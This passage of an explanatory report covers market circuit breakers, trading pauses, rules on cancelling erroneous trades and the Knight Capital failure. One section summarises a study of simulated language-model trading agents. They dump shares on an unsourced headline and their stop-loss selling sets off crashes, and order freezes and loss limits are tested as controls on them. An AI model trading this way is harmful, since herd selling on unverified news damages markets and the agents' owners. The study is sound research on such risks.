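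The 15-second wait is meant to distinguish a brief shortage of buyers from a real change in value. If other traders can quickly fill a gap in the order book, trading does not pause. If the company has just announced bad news, nobody will want to pay $38 and trading will pause, giving people time to read the announcement.

Limit Up-Limit Down slows a fall and splits it into steps, but a share can still fall a long way. If trades over the last five minutes average $39, the band moves to between $37.05 and $40.95, and the price can then fall further. The limits depend on the reference price being right, and it was wrong for many securities on 24 August 2015 and for Berkshire Hathaway on 3 June 2024.

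The rules cover exchanges, other automated trading venues and brokers that fill customers' orders themselves, whereas the NYSE's slowdown applied only to the NYSE. The SEC had the NYSE retire the slowdown, over the exchange's objections, before the new limits arrived. Even if it had helped, a slowdown on one exchange would have been awkward to combine with a rule meant to work the same way everywhere.

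### New market-wide limits

The SEC approved new market-wide circuit breakers together with Limit Up-Limit Down. The deadline for both was 4 February 2013. The table compares the new market-wide rules with those in force during the Flash Crash.

| | Rules on 6 May 2010 | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Index | Dow Jones Industrial Average | S&P 500 |
| Falls from the previous close that trigger a halt | 10%, 20%, 30% | 7%, 13%, 20% |
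| Length of a temporary halt | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 15 minutes |
| Time from which the smallest fall triggers no halt | 2:30 p.m. | 3:25 p.m. |
| How often exchanges recalculate the limits | Every quarter | Every day |

A fall of 20% still closes the market for the day. The shorter halts made lower limits easier to accept, since stopping the whole market for 15 minutes is much less disruptive than stopping it for an hour or two. They also made it possible to halt trading late in the afternoon, because a 15-minute halt at 3:24 p.m. ends well before the 4 p.m. close.

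The new rules would have stopped the market on 6 May 2010, because SPY, the fund that tracks the S&P 500, fell as far as 8.5% below its previous close, past the 7% limit. The halt would have started at about 2:45 p.m., around the time the E-mini resumed trading, and would have stopped trading in every US share and share-index future until about 3 p.m. It would have been much longer and broader than the CME's five-second pause, and would have covered the recovery as well as part of the fall.

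### Authority over every venue

After these repairs, a share still trades on many exchanges and inside many brokers' systems. The SEC did not try to copy the CME's single order book, but all the venues now have to follow the same halts, and any that does not must answer to the SEC or FINRA.

On 8 July 2015, the NYSE suspended trading after a technical fault at 11:32 a.m. and did not resume until 3:10 p.m., but other venues went on trading the shares it listed. Trading those shares became more expensive. An SEC analysis found that their average spread rose from 0.183% of the price at 11:24 a.m. to 0.269% at 11:43, or from about 9 cents to about 13 on a $50 share, though some of that increase may have come before the suspension. If prices had been collapsing that morning, the NYSE could have suspended trading without halting the fall.

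On 6 May, the CME could stop trading in the E-mini by changing the state of its own system, without contacting anyone. Pausing trading in a share is much harder, because it also requires an exchange with the right to declare the pause, a feed that carries the announcement to every venue, and software at each venue that refuses trades until the pause ends. Any of these can fail, as the feed did on 3 June 2024, when no venue had a correct limit of its own to use instead.

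## Did the halts limit the damage?

According to *The Flash Crash*, the E-mini fell 5.1% in the thirteen minutes before the CME's five-second pause on 6 May 2010 and rose 6.4% in the 23 minutes after it. The timing suggests that the pause ended the crash, but does not prove it.

CME Group credited the pause with the rally, arguing that the orders traders entered during it supplied the buying that the market lacked. The regulators' staffs gave a similar account. A slide that the SEC published in May 2010 dated the start of the rebound to the pause. Drum (2010), a blogger at *Mother Jones*, quoted the final report as saying that selling pressure was "partly alleviated" during the pause and buying interest increased. That wording gives the order of events but does not claim that the pause caused the recovery. The commissioners of the CFTC and SEC expressed no view on their staffs' findings.

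The caution was justified, because nobody can rerun that afternoon without the pause. Stop Logic also starts only when a price is about to fall unusually fast through a thin order book, which may be when bargain hunters are ready to step in anyway. A proper test would compare many such falls, some with a pause and some without.

The mutual fund company's program also went on selling. According to FOW, it had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 p.m. It sold the other 40,000, worth about $2.2 billion, by 2:51, while the price was rising. So if the pause worked, it did so by bringing in buyers for those 40,000 contracts and everyone else's sales, not by removing the seller that took most of the blame. Those buyers may have come because they had five seconds to think, or because the E-mini was now cheap.

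The pause did not protect individual shares and funds, whose worst prices came after it.

Andrei Kirilenko and his co-authors still recommend short pauses in *The Flash Crash*, for a reason that doesn't depend on this one example. When a price is about to move, the fastest traders race to take the last contracts at the old price, which speeds up the move. A pause followed by an auction ends the race, because everyone's orders then execute together. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a committee advising the SEC and CFTC thought the five-second pause had worked well on 6 May but worried that five seconds would be too short after a major news event.

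### Selling before the door closes

The prospect of a halt can also make people sell early. Suppose trading stops when the market is down 7%, and a fund needs to sell today. At 6% down, the fund has good reason to sell immediately, and if many funds do the same, the market reaches 7% sooner. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) attributes it to traders' fear that they will be stuck with their positions once the price hits the limit.

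Much of the older evidence concerns daily price limits, which do not always stop trading, and it is mixed. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits in the Chinese Stock Markets* (2015) reviews some of it. Arak and Cook found no magnet effect in US Treasury bond futures, where prices tended to turn back instead. Hsieh and colleagues found a magnet effect at both the upper and lower limits in a year of trading data for 439 Taiwanese shares.

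In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2017), Chen, Petukhov and Wang used a mathematical model to show that the effect can arise even if nobody panics. The model has one stock, one riskless bond and two investors who disagree about how fast the company's dividend will grow. The optimist borrows to hold extra shares. Both investors know that if the stock's price falls by a fraction α from its opening level S₀, to (1 − α)S₀, the stock market closes for the rest of the day.

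Without that rule, the price is an average of what the two investors think the share is worth, weighted by their wealth. If the optimist thinks it is worth $100, the pessimist thinks $90, and the optimist has 80% of the wealth, the price is about $98. Just before the market closes, the optimist has to sell shares until he owes nothing, because if the news got worse during the closure he could not sell and might be unable to repay what he borrowed to buy them. The price then depends only on the pessimist's valuation, however little money he has, and falls to $90.

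The optimist sees this coming and starts to reduce his borrowing earlier, which has several effects:

- The price is lower all day than it would be without the breaker.
- Price swings grow as the limit gets closer.
- The price becomes more likely to reach the limit within a given time. This difference is tiny when the price is far from the limit and grows as the price approaches, then vanishes at the limit itself, where a halt is certain either way.

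The swings are larger when the pessimist is poorer, which surprised the economists. In the example, if he held half of the total wealth, the price before the halt would be about $95, so it would have only $5 left to fall instead of $8.

The model also implies that regulators will underestimate how often a breaker will trigger if they rely on price records from before it existed, and so may set the limit too tight. However, the breaker in the model does make very large gaps between the day's highest and lowest prices rarer.

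Chen and his co-authors offer their model as a way to measure the harm circuit breakers do. Its market works perfectly until someone adds a breaker, so the breaker has nothing to repair, and the result doesn't show that halts do more harm than good. The case for halts starts from a market that is already failing. In *Circuit breakers and market runs*, Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024) compare a crash to a bank run, with people selling because they fear that others will sell first. A halt can interrupt such a run, though they also describe circuit breakers as poorly understood and too little studied.

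The published version of the model, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), adds a test on market data, which Vereckey describes in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management. Market-wide halts are too rare to study by themselves, so the economists measured the "distance to circuit breaker", which is how far the market still has to fall before the next limit. A market that is down 4%, for example, is three percentage points from the 7% limit. Using E-mini transactions between 2013 and 2020, they looked at how trading changed as this distance shrank. The results matched the model. Price swings grew, and grew faster near the limit. Large falls became more likely relative to large rises, and trading volume rose above normal.

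A breaker's effect is hard to isolate because a market close to the limit has just fallen a long way, and large falls make markets volatile with or without a breaker. There were also few such cases to study. Between the introduction of Limit Up-Limit Down and early 2021, the S&P 500 fell 6% or more during the day on only five days, all between 9 and 18 March 2020.

### China's four-day breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after a turbulent 2015. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall would close the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index hit both limits, reaching the second seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it hit both again, and the trading day lasted about half an hour. The regulator suspended the breaker that day.

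This looks like the magnet effect, which the design would have encouraged. When trading reopened after a 5% fall, a further drop of only two percentage points would prevent investors from selling until the next day. In the United States, the gap between the 7% halt and a full-day closure is thirteen points. In Chen's model, the halt lasts for the rest of the day, so the model fits China's second limit much better than a 15-minute pause. The US market had a similar problem in October 1997, when the limits were also close together and the second one closed the market early.

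Two days of trading can't prove it, because investors had other reasons to sell that week. Chen told Vereckey that China's limits were too tight for a market whose prices normally move a lot, so ordinary bad news could start a halt. A halt triggered by disorder instead of a price fall might work better. The separate model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* also produces a magnet effect, but the effect is smaller if the halt depends on volatility.

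### Four halts in March 2020

Trading in US shares halted market-wide four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. These were the first such halts since 1997. The SEC asked the exchanges and FINRA to study them, and they formed the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group (2021), with advisers from large trading and investment firms. The table shows the S&P 500 on the four days, with falls measured from the previous close.

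| Date | Halt began | Largest fall that day | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12.2% | 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 9.8% | 5.2% |

The halts did what the rules required. All 9,000 or more listed securities stopped trading, and every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The CME was slower because its staff stopped futures trading by hand after hearing the announcement on a conference call. That took about a minute, and around 4,400 contracts traded during these delays.

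It is harder to tell whether the halts calmed the market. The group measured how far the midpoint between the best bid and best offer moved each second. These moves were larger on the halt days than in January or on other turbulent days that spring, but after trading reopened they shrank to about the level of the other turbulent days. The group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. But three of the four started within six minutes of the opening, when prices normally move most, so the swings would probably have shrunk later in the morning anyway. The index also fell further after every halt.

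The group saw that further fall as evidence against a magnet effect. The index went past 7% and never reached 13%, so neither limit seemed to attract it. This is reasonable evidence about the 13% limit, especially on 16 March, when the index came within a percentage point of it. It is much weaker evidence about the 7% limit, because the magnet effect concerns trading before a halt. On 16 March, shares traded for one second before the halt. On all three early-halt days, the E-mini had already hit its 5% overnight limit before shares opened. 18 March was the only day when the market slid towards the limit over a couple of hours.

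Other researchers disagreed about how the market behaved as it neared the limit. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that the falls were large and seemed to speed up towards the limit. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade association, used detailed trade and quote data and found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts, which does not fit the magnet effect. It also found that, on average, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative afterwards. Exchanges run the halts, so they and their trade association have an interest in this result. Chen saw no obvious sign of dysfunction as the market neared the limit, and suggested to Vereckey that the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

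Opinion among practitioners moved towards keeping the 7% limit. In 2016 a subcommittee advising the SEC had suggested going back to 10%, citing China, but the one member who also sat on the working group changed position after March 2020. The CME, however, changed its own rules in October 2020. Its overnight limit on the E-mini is now 7%, and after a market-wide halt the E-mini reopens five minutes before shares do, to give share traders a reference price.

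### Pauses that repeated

Pauses in single securities have a mixed record too. On 24 August 2015, the exchange-traded products that paused did so more than three times each on average, so five minutes was probably too short in many cases for buyers and sellers to settle on a sensible price. Most of that day's pauses also began while prices were rising, so many of them delayed the recovery.

How trading restarts seems to matter as much as the halt itself. After the March 2020 halts, the working group counted how many exchange-traded products went into a Limit Up-Limit Down pause soon after reopening. Some exchanges limited how far the reopening price could be from a reference price and extended the auction if the price would fall outside that range, but Nasdaq did not at the time. Products without the extension were more likely to pause again within five minutes, and within thirty. This comparison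 is suggestive at best, because the products on different exchanges also differed in other ways. Nasdaq has since added the extension.

### Trading agents that stop and trading agents that sell

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions in software or the world. Some investors now use agents built on language models to trade shares. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena (2026) simulated hundreds of these agents to test how they would affect a market and which kinds of halt would help.

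Wang and Saxena first asked three language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, what to do with 300 shares in 108 market situations, three times each. In half of the situations, they included an unsourced headline saying that the SEC was investigating the company. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time the headline appeared and Luna sold 77% of the time, nearly always the entire holding. Wang and Saxena then built simulated agents that bought and sold with the measured probabilities, each deciding once every four minutes.

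The simulated market has one share with a constant true value of $100. Traders who know this buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100. That makes it possible to check the basic results by hand:

- A program selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 a second. The informed traders absorb that once the price is $2.50 too low, and the simulation produced a 2.6% fall.
- A program selling 220,000 shares over five minutes sells about 733 a second. That takes a fall of about $9.17, and the simulation produced 9.2%, much like the Dow's fall on 6 May 2010.

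The fake headline alone moved the price by 0.1% without agents, but with 400 agents it caused a fall of at least 5% in every run. The 9.2% crash deepened to 17.3% with DeepSeek agents, because they sold into falling prices. Luna agents ignored price moves and did not deepen the crash.

Wang and Saxena then added Limit Up-Limit Down to the simulated market. It did not trigger a pause in any of 300 runs with the headline, because the agents' orders arrived over about four minutes and the reference price, a five-minute average, fell along with the market. If a price slides steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes, the average is about $96.80 and the lower limit is about $91.96, so the price stays just above the limit. In the larger crash, the mechanism triggered an average of two pauses per run and cut the fall from 17.3% to 12.9%.

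Controls on the agents worked better. One froze their new orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall within a minute, without waiting for the language model to respond. Another capped each agent's holding and barred it from trading once it had lost 3%. With both in place, the headline caused a fall of only 1.1%, and the agents no longer deepened the 9.2% crash, though the controls did not reduce the crash itself. But the freeze also stopped agents in calm markets, an average of 0.6 times an hour for DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times for Gemini agents.

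The result changed when the 3% loss limit made agents sell instead of stop, as an ordinary stop-loss does. The price then fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. For example, if 400 agents each bought 300 shares at $100, they would together hold 120,000 shares and all reach a 3% loss at $97. Each share sold lowers the simulated price by at least $0.0004, so selling all of them at once would lower it by at least $48, and by more if the market is already volatile. In practice, a few agents reach the limit first, and their sales push others over it. The freeze did not help because the stop-loss orders bypassed it.

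A stop-loss is a sensible way for a single investor to limit losses. But when hundreds of agents holding the same share use one, each sale causes the next agent's loss. An agent that stops trading instead leaves its owner holding a falling share but adds no selling. The CME built Stop Logic to interrupt the same kind of selling cascade.

In the simulation, stopping did not leave owners worse off, even when the bad news was true. When the share's real value fell by 8%, agents without controls pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their owners ended up 4 to 6 percentage points behind people who kept their shares.

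These results depend on a simplified market, about as deep as the market for a thinly traded share, and on agents that act at nearly the same time. When Wang and Saxena gave each agent its own decision cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market after the headline in 13% of runs rather than every run, though 600 agents still crashed it in 97%. The crash rates were the same whether the live Luna model made the decisions or the simulation used the measured probabilities.

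The simulation also leaves out the most damaging stops of 6 May 2010, when market makers' programs stopped trading and took buyers out of the market. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, the informed traders keep buying however far the price falls, so a stop removes sellers and some bargain-hunting agents, but never the main source of buying.

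## What counted as a clearly erroneous trade, and who decided?

Someone who has sold a $40 share for a cent can get it back only if an exchange cancels the sale. Exchanges do this only for clearly erroneous trades, meaning trades priced so far from the reference price that the exchange's rules allow it to cancel them. Despite the name, exchanges look almost entirely at the price and hardly at all at whether anyone made an error. Many of the sellers whose trades they cancelled after 6 May 2010 had meant to sell. Two years later, the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of orders that nobody had meant to send, and it had to honour nearly all of the resulting trades.

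### A different standard at each exchange

Until October 2009 each exchange had its own standard. According to the SEC (2009), some exchanges cancelled a trade only if its price differed from the price just before it by more than a set percentage, while others left more to the judgement of their officials. Their deadlines for starting and finishing a review also differed. So two people could sell shares in the same company at the same bad price at the same time on different exchanges, and only one of them would get the shares back.

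An older Nasdaq rule, as the SEC described it when Nasdaq proposed changes, gave traders until the end of the day to complain about a trade. Officials could cancel the trade, uphold it or decline to act. Nasdaq wanted to cut the time for complaints to 30 minutes and let officials change a trade's price or size as well as cancel it.

Nasdaq warned members in its guidance that a firm might not get a trade canceled just by saying it had made a mistake. Otherwise, a trader could buy 10,000 shares at $30, wait a few minutes, and then report a typing error if the price fell to $29 or keep quiet if it rose to $31, and the seller would lose in both cases.

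The differences between exchanges became a serious problem in autumn 2008, when very volatile markets produced many more erroneous trades. The exchanges, led by NYSE Arca, then worked with SEC staff on a common rule, which took effect on 5 October 2009. Under it, an exchange could cancel a trade only if the price was at least a certain distance from the reference price, usually the last price on the consolidated tape:

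- 10% for shares priced at $25 or less
- 5% for shares priced above $25 and up to $50
- 3% for shares priced above $50

These percentages doubled before the market opened and after it closed. If an event involved five or more securities, the figure was 10% for all of them at any time of day. A firm generally had 30 minutes to ask for a review, and the exchange had another 30 minutes to decide. An officer of the exchange made the decision, and could also start a review without a complaint.

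The percentages were minimums, so an exchange could not cancel a trade in a $30 share that was 4% out of line. But it could decide after the trades to raise the cutoff to 20% or 50%.

### The 60% decision

Seven months later, on 6 May, hundreds of securities traded at strange prices. The guideline for five or more securities therefore applied, and the exchanges could have cancelled trades 10% or more from the reference price. They and FINRA used their discretion to set the threshold at 60% instead, and cancelled 20,761 trades.

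If a share's reference price was $30, the 10% guideline would have covered sales at $27 or below, but the 60% threshold covered only sales at $12 or below. Someone who sold 100 shares at $13 received $1,300 for shares worth $3,000, a loss of $1,700. Someone who sold 100 shares at the worse price of $12 got them back, and they were soon worth about $3,000 again.

A high threshold had some merit. The whole market had fallen sharply, so a price 10% down was not obviously absurd. A 10% cut-off would have cancelled many more trades, at a cost to the people on the other side.

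A cancellation can cost a trader more than a lost bargain. Suppose a trader bought 1,000 of those $30 shares at $10 and sold them a minute later at $25, for an apparent profit of $15,000. The exchange cancelled the purchase because it was 67% below the reference price, but let the sale stand because it was only 17% below. The trader now owed 1,000 shares that he did not own, and buying them at $30 would turn the profit into a loss of $5,000. After Nasdaq cancelled some trades in December 2012, Mark Turner of the brokerage Instinet wrote that traders who had already sold what they bought faced a risk they had not foreseen (Treasury & Risk, *Nasdaq Cancels Some Trades*, 2012).

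The timing made it worse on 6 May. Some trading firms had stepped back partly because they feared cancellations, and nobody could tell them what the threshold would be. McIntyre (2010), in *Nasdaq Will Cancel Trades, NYSE Arca May As Well*, reported that day that Nasdaq had set its threshold at 60%, while NYSE Arca had said only that it might cancel trades too. BATS, another exchange, later told the SEC that the exchanges had needed the time to agree on the percentage, and that choosing the reference price had "nothing to do" with the delay.

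In June 2010 the SEC (2010) criticised the exchanges for this, saying that there was no clearly defined standard for cancelling trades because exchanges could choose the percentage themselves. Its *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Changes Relating to Clearly Erroneous Transactions* (2010) cited reports that the lack of clear guidelines, and of any openness about the 60% figure, had added to investors' confusion. One of the statements it cited came from Knight Capital's general counsel.

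### Six-week-old trades

The exchanges also had some freedom over their own deadlines, as a case from June 2010 shows. Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* (2011) describes how an error put ten times the correct number of US Bancorp preferred shares into accounts at several brokerage firms. The shares traded at about $80 on 16, 17 and 18 June, when the correct price was about $800. The NYSE halted trading once the mistake was found.

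A price 90% too low would have counted as clearly erroneous under any test, but the deadline for cancelling the trades had passed. Even in extraordinary circumstances, an NYSE officer had to act before the market opened on the next trading day. On 23 July the exchange announced that the trades would stand. Four days later it reversed its decision by filing a new interpretation of its rule with the SEC. Under this interpretation, all the trades over the three days counted as one event, and because the shares had not traded since the halt, the "next trading day" was the day they reopened. The NYSE could therefore cancel the trades about six weeks after they took place.

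The new interpretation was probably fair to the sellers, who had received a tenth of what their shares were worth. But anyone who had read the rule in June, or the announcement on 23 July, would have expected the trades to stand.

### The rules of September 2010

In September 2010 the SEC approved rules that set the percentage in advance for most events. The rules began as a pilot, which meant they were temporary but the SEC could extend them.

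| Event | Usual reference price | Exchanges cancel trades this far away |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than five securities | Last price on the tape | 10%, 5% or 3%, by share price |
| Five to 19 securities | Last price on the tape | 10% |
| 20 or more securities | Price at a time the exchanges choose together | 30% |
| A pause in a single share | Price that triggered the pause | 10%, 5% or 3%, by share price |

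The last row covers trades that still go through before every venue has stopped. Exchanges could no longer choose a higher threshold for the larger events. On a day like 6 May, a $30 share in the 20-or-more category would have had a cut-off of $21, so the person who sold at $13 would have got the shares back.

The exchanges would also have cancelled Procter & Gamble's worst trade, at $39.37, under the new rules. The single-share pauses covered the company because it belonged to the S&P 500. A fall from $62 would have triggered a pause at about $55.80, and the exchanges would have cancelled any later trade at about $54.10 or below.

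The rules narrowed the exchanges' discretion in two other ways. Officials could weigh additional factors, such as news about a company, only in small events with no trading pause. The exchanges also deleted a phrase that had let them cancel trades because of "extraordinary market conditions or other circumstances". They could still make an exception for a computer malfunction in an exchange's own system, but no longer for one in a trading firm's system.

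The SEC received nine letters about the proposals, and several writers still found them too vague. The fund manager BlackRock and another firm, CSS, complained that exchanges could still choose the reference price in some cases. BATS replied that it needed this freedom because the last sale was sometimes a poor reference price. The broker Newedge wanted "no-bust" zones, price ranges within which a trade would always stand.

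Other letter writers objected to the numbers. One pointed out that measuring from the pause price roughly doubled the range of bad prices at which trades would stand. For a $20 share, the pause starts at $18 and the cut-off is 10% below that, at $16.20. Someone who sold at $16.50, a fall of 17.5%, would have no remedy, though under the 2009 minimum the exchange could have cancelled any sale at $18 or below. Another worried that a trader could deliberately cause one more bad trade to move an event into the largest category, which would raise the cut-off for every security from 10% to 30%.

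Four writers wanted exchanges to adjust the price of a bad trade instead of cancelling it. If the trader had to pay the seller $27 a share instead of $10, for instance, he would lose $2,000 on the 1,000 shares he had resold at $25, but he would not have to replace them in a market that might still be in chaos. The SEC called the existing proposals a first step and did not delay them to consider this idea.

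Knight Capital also wrote, preferring a "principles-based approach" to fixed percentages, especially for thinly traded shares and prices that moved on news. Two years later, the fixed percentages cost Knight a great deal of money.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight was a broker and market maker that handled roughly 10% of all trading in listed US shares. Its SMARS program split each customer order into smaller orders for different exchanges, and did not use machine learning. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes in detail how SMARS failed.

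SMARS still contained code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped sending orders once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, if a customer's order reached Power Peg, the code would keep sending orders even after filling it.

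In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new NYSE programme for retail orders, due to start on 1 August. Knight's programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight SMARS servers. Nobody checked, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

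From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not act on them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new retail orders correctly. The eighth read the flag in the old way and sent orders to exchanges continuously.

Knight's staff could see a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop orders. SMARS kept running while they looked for the cause. They then removed the new code from the seven working servers, presumably because they suspected it was at fault, and this made those servers run Power Peg as well.

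According to the SEC (2013), SMARS sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Those orders produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies that it did not want, and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others.

### Why most of Knight's trades stood

The NYSE found irregular trading in 140 stocks during those 45 minutes, according to City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. Because more than 20 stocks were involved, the 30% threshold applied. Valetkevitch and Mikolajczak, in *Error by Knight Capital rips through US stock market*, reported that the NYSE measured price moves from each stock's opening price and cancelled trades in only six.

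One of the six was Wizzard Software, a tiny company whose shares had closed at $3.50 the day before and rose as high as $14.76. Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Trading Malfunction Spooks Trading On New York Stock Exchange* (2012) gives Wizzard's cut-off as $4.68, which implies an opening price of $3.60. A purchase at $14.76 was therefore void, while a purchase at $4.60, 28% above the opening price, stood.

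Most of the affected shares moved much less than that. Molycorp, a mining company, traded between $14.35 and $17.50 in the first 45 minutes. The low was 18% below the high, a large swing for 45 minutes, but no trade in that range could be 30% away from an opening price that was also within it. The SEC later counted 37 stocks whose price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

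Knight lost about $461 million (Wagner, 2012, *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*) because it bought and sold so many shares at slightly bad prices. The loss was about 7% of the $6.65 billion of unwanted positions. A test that examines one trade at a time and ignores prices less than 30% away from the reference price will miss almost all of an error like this.

A rule based on intent would have given the opposite result, because no one at Knight wanted these trades and the firm could prove it. The 2009 and 2010 rules defined a clearly erroneous trade as one with an obvious error in any of its terms, including the number of shares. But for listed shares, the percentages that decided the outcome applied only to the price, so they would not help a buyer who typed 10,000 instead of 1,000 and paid the normal price.

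Knight asked for more cancellations, but the SEC refused to go beyond the rules, according to a Wall Street Journal report discussed in Better Markets' *Please Tell the Regulators That There Was A Wall St Created Financial* (2012). Tom Joyce, Knight's chief executive, argued that one big mistake by "some knucklehead or series of knuckleheads" should not put a whole firm at risk. He expected regulators to review the rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital CEO expects new rules to avoid trading glitches* (2012).

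Schapiro, the SEC chairman, disagreed. She said in Financial Planning's *Schapiro* that there was no good reason to "socialize the losses" from Knight's technology mistakes and that she had no concrete plan to change the rules.

She had the better argument. Someone who sold Molycorp shares to Knight at a price 5% above normal had no way of knowing that the buyer was a broken program. If the exchanges had cancelled 4 million such trades, thousands of traders would have found that they still held shares they thought they had sold, or still owed shares they thought they had bought back. Knight was also the only party that could have prevented the error, by checking that all eight of its servers had been updated. Still, the SEC found that Knight's orders had given some other traders worse prices than they would otherwise have got, and the exchanges cancelled those trades only if they were past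 the 30% line.

Bloomberg instead blamed the post-2010 rules for nearly ruining Knight. Its report, excerpted in It's Weird Weird Weird World's *Knight's $440 Million Loss Sealed By New Rules* (2012), contrasted the case with an error about ten years earlier, when Knight mistakenly sold about a million of its own shares and officials agreed to void the trades. However, the two errors were very different. In the earlier one, the shares sold for an average of $0.83 after closing at $6.35, according to WatersTechnology's *Technology Bug Bites Knight*. That is 87% below the close, so the 2010 rules would also have allowed officials to void those trades.

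Bloomberg had a point about the larger event. Under the 2009 rules, the exchanges could have chosen a threshold as low as 10% on 1 August 2012 and cancelled trades in more of the 37 stocks that moved at least that much. The new rules fixed the threshold at 30%. Even with a 10% threshold, Knight would have kept most of its loss, because most of the trades were at less extreme prices.

Knight survived for a while because a group of investors, including other trading firms, put in $400 million in exchange for stock convertible into 73% of the company. In July 2013 it merged with one of them, Getco. Three months later the SEC fined Knight $12 million under a rule that requires brokers to have controls that stop erroneous orders before they reach the market. The SEC had adopted the rule in November 2010, and this was its first case under it. By then, the SEC let exchanges cancel trades at absurd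 prices but made brokers catch their own mistaken orders or pay for them.

### Fewer reviews by day, and more reliance on them at night

In 2010, a commenter told the SEC that futures-style price limits "would virtually eliminate clearly erroneous trades". This was roughly right. Since 2013, price bands have prevented most trades at absurd prices, so exchanges have far fewer to cancel. The pilot rules continued alongside the bands, and in 2022 Nasdaq asked the SEC to make an amended version permanent because it gave traders more certainty.

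The Texas Stock Exchange's *Clearly Erroneous Execution Rules* (2026), a notice from July 2026, describes the rule that US stock exchanges now share. While the bands are operating during the regular trading day, a trade inside them stands. Exchanges review a trade only in a few situations:

- The bands do not cover the share.
- The bands were not available at the time, or a fault at the exchange let a trade through outside them.
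- The trade took place after the share's listing exchange had declared a halt.
- The reference price was clearly wrong, because of a new issue or a corporate action such as a share split, or because trading had resumed after a pause without an auction.

In the second and third situations, the exchange judges the price by the same percentage that sets the width of the band, so an official no longer has to choose a number. The second situation covers the low Berkshire Hathaway trades of 3 June 2024, but none of the four covers the high ones.

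The bands would probably not have saved Knight much money. Around the opening they are 10% wide on each side for large companies and 20% for most others, and a typical bad price that morning would have fallen within them. The bands would have slowed the jump in Wizzard's shares, but Wizzard was a tiny part of the loss. A firm that makes the same mistake today would have even fewer of its trades cancelled, because the bands would prevent most of the extreme ones and the rest would stand.

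Outside the regular trading day, shares have no price bands. The SEC's *Order Granting Accelerated Approval of a Proposed Rule Change* (April 2026) approves Nasdaq's plan to trade 23 hours a day, five days a week. Nasdaq will rely on the clearly erroneous rules in the new overnight session, an approach it said is consistent with other exchanges' extended hours. Fewer people trade at night, so a single large order is more likely to run through the few bids and reach an absurd price. Without bands to block that trade, both sides will have to wait for an exchange officer to decide whether it stands.

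## Why could a completed trade still be cancelled?

An exchange officer can void a share trade hours after it happened because the seller has at first only promised to deliver the shares, and the buyer to pay, on a later date. The swap of shares for money is called settlement. In May 2010 it came three business days after the trade, so shares sold for a cent on Thursday 6 May were not due to change hands until Tuesday 11 May. The exchanges agreed on their cancellations after Thursday's close, before anyone had delivered the shares or paid for them.

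### From the trade to the shares

Once an exchange has matched a buyer with a seller, it sends the details to a clearing house, which guarantees both sides of the trade. For US shares this is the National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC), which acts as buyer to every seller and seller to every buyer (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *The Launch Of DTCC's Tokenization Service*, 2026). If the selling firm goes bankrupt the next day, the buyer still gets its shares, because NSCC must deliver them.

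NSCC then nets the trades. Suppose a broker's customers buy 10,000 shares of a company in one day and sell 9,400. The broker has made hundreds of trades, but NSCC owes it only the difference, 600 shares. NSCC passes these net amounts to its sister company, the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which holds shares in bulk for brokers and banks, and DTC updates their accounts. The shares typically stay in the name of DTC's nominee, Cede & Co., and each broker keeps its own record of which customer owns what.

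Cancelling a trade at this stage takes little work. If an exchange voids a purchase of 100 shares by one of those customers, the broker is due 500 shares instead of 600, and the selling firm has 100 fewer to deliver. After settlement, cancelling it would require new transfers from people who may already have sold the shares or spent the money.

The exchanges still had to hurry on 6 May. They sent their trade data late, and NSCC delayed its end-of-day processing, mainly because of the large number of cancelled trades, according to the CFTC and SEC staffs. Everything then ran normally, and every firm met its payments on Friday morning.

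Futures leave less time to cancel a trade. Every day, the CME's clearing house sets a closing price for each contract, collects cash from the firms that have lost money and pays it to those that have gained. For 6 May it moved about $4.07 billion. Cancelling a futures trade a day or two later would therefore have meant getting some of that cash back.

### A shorter window

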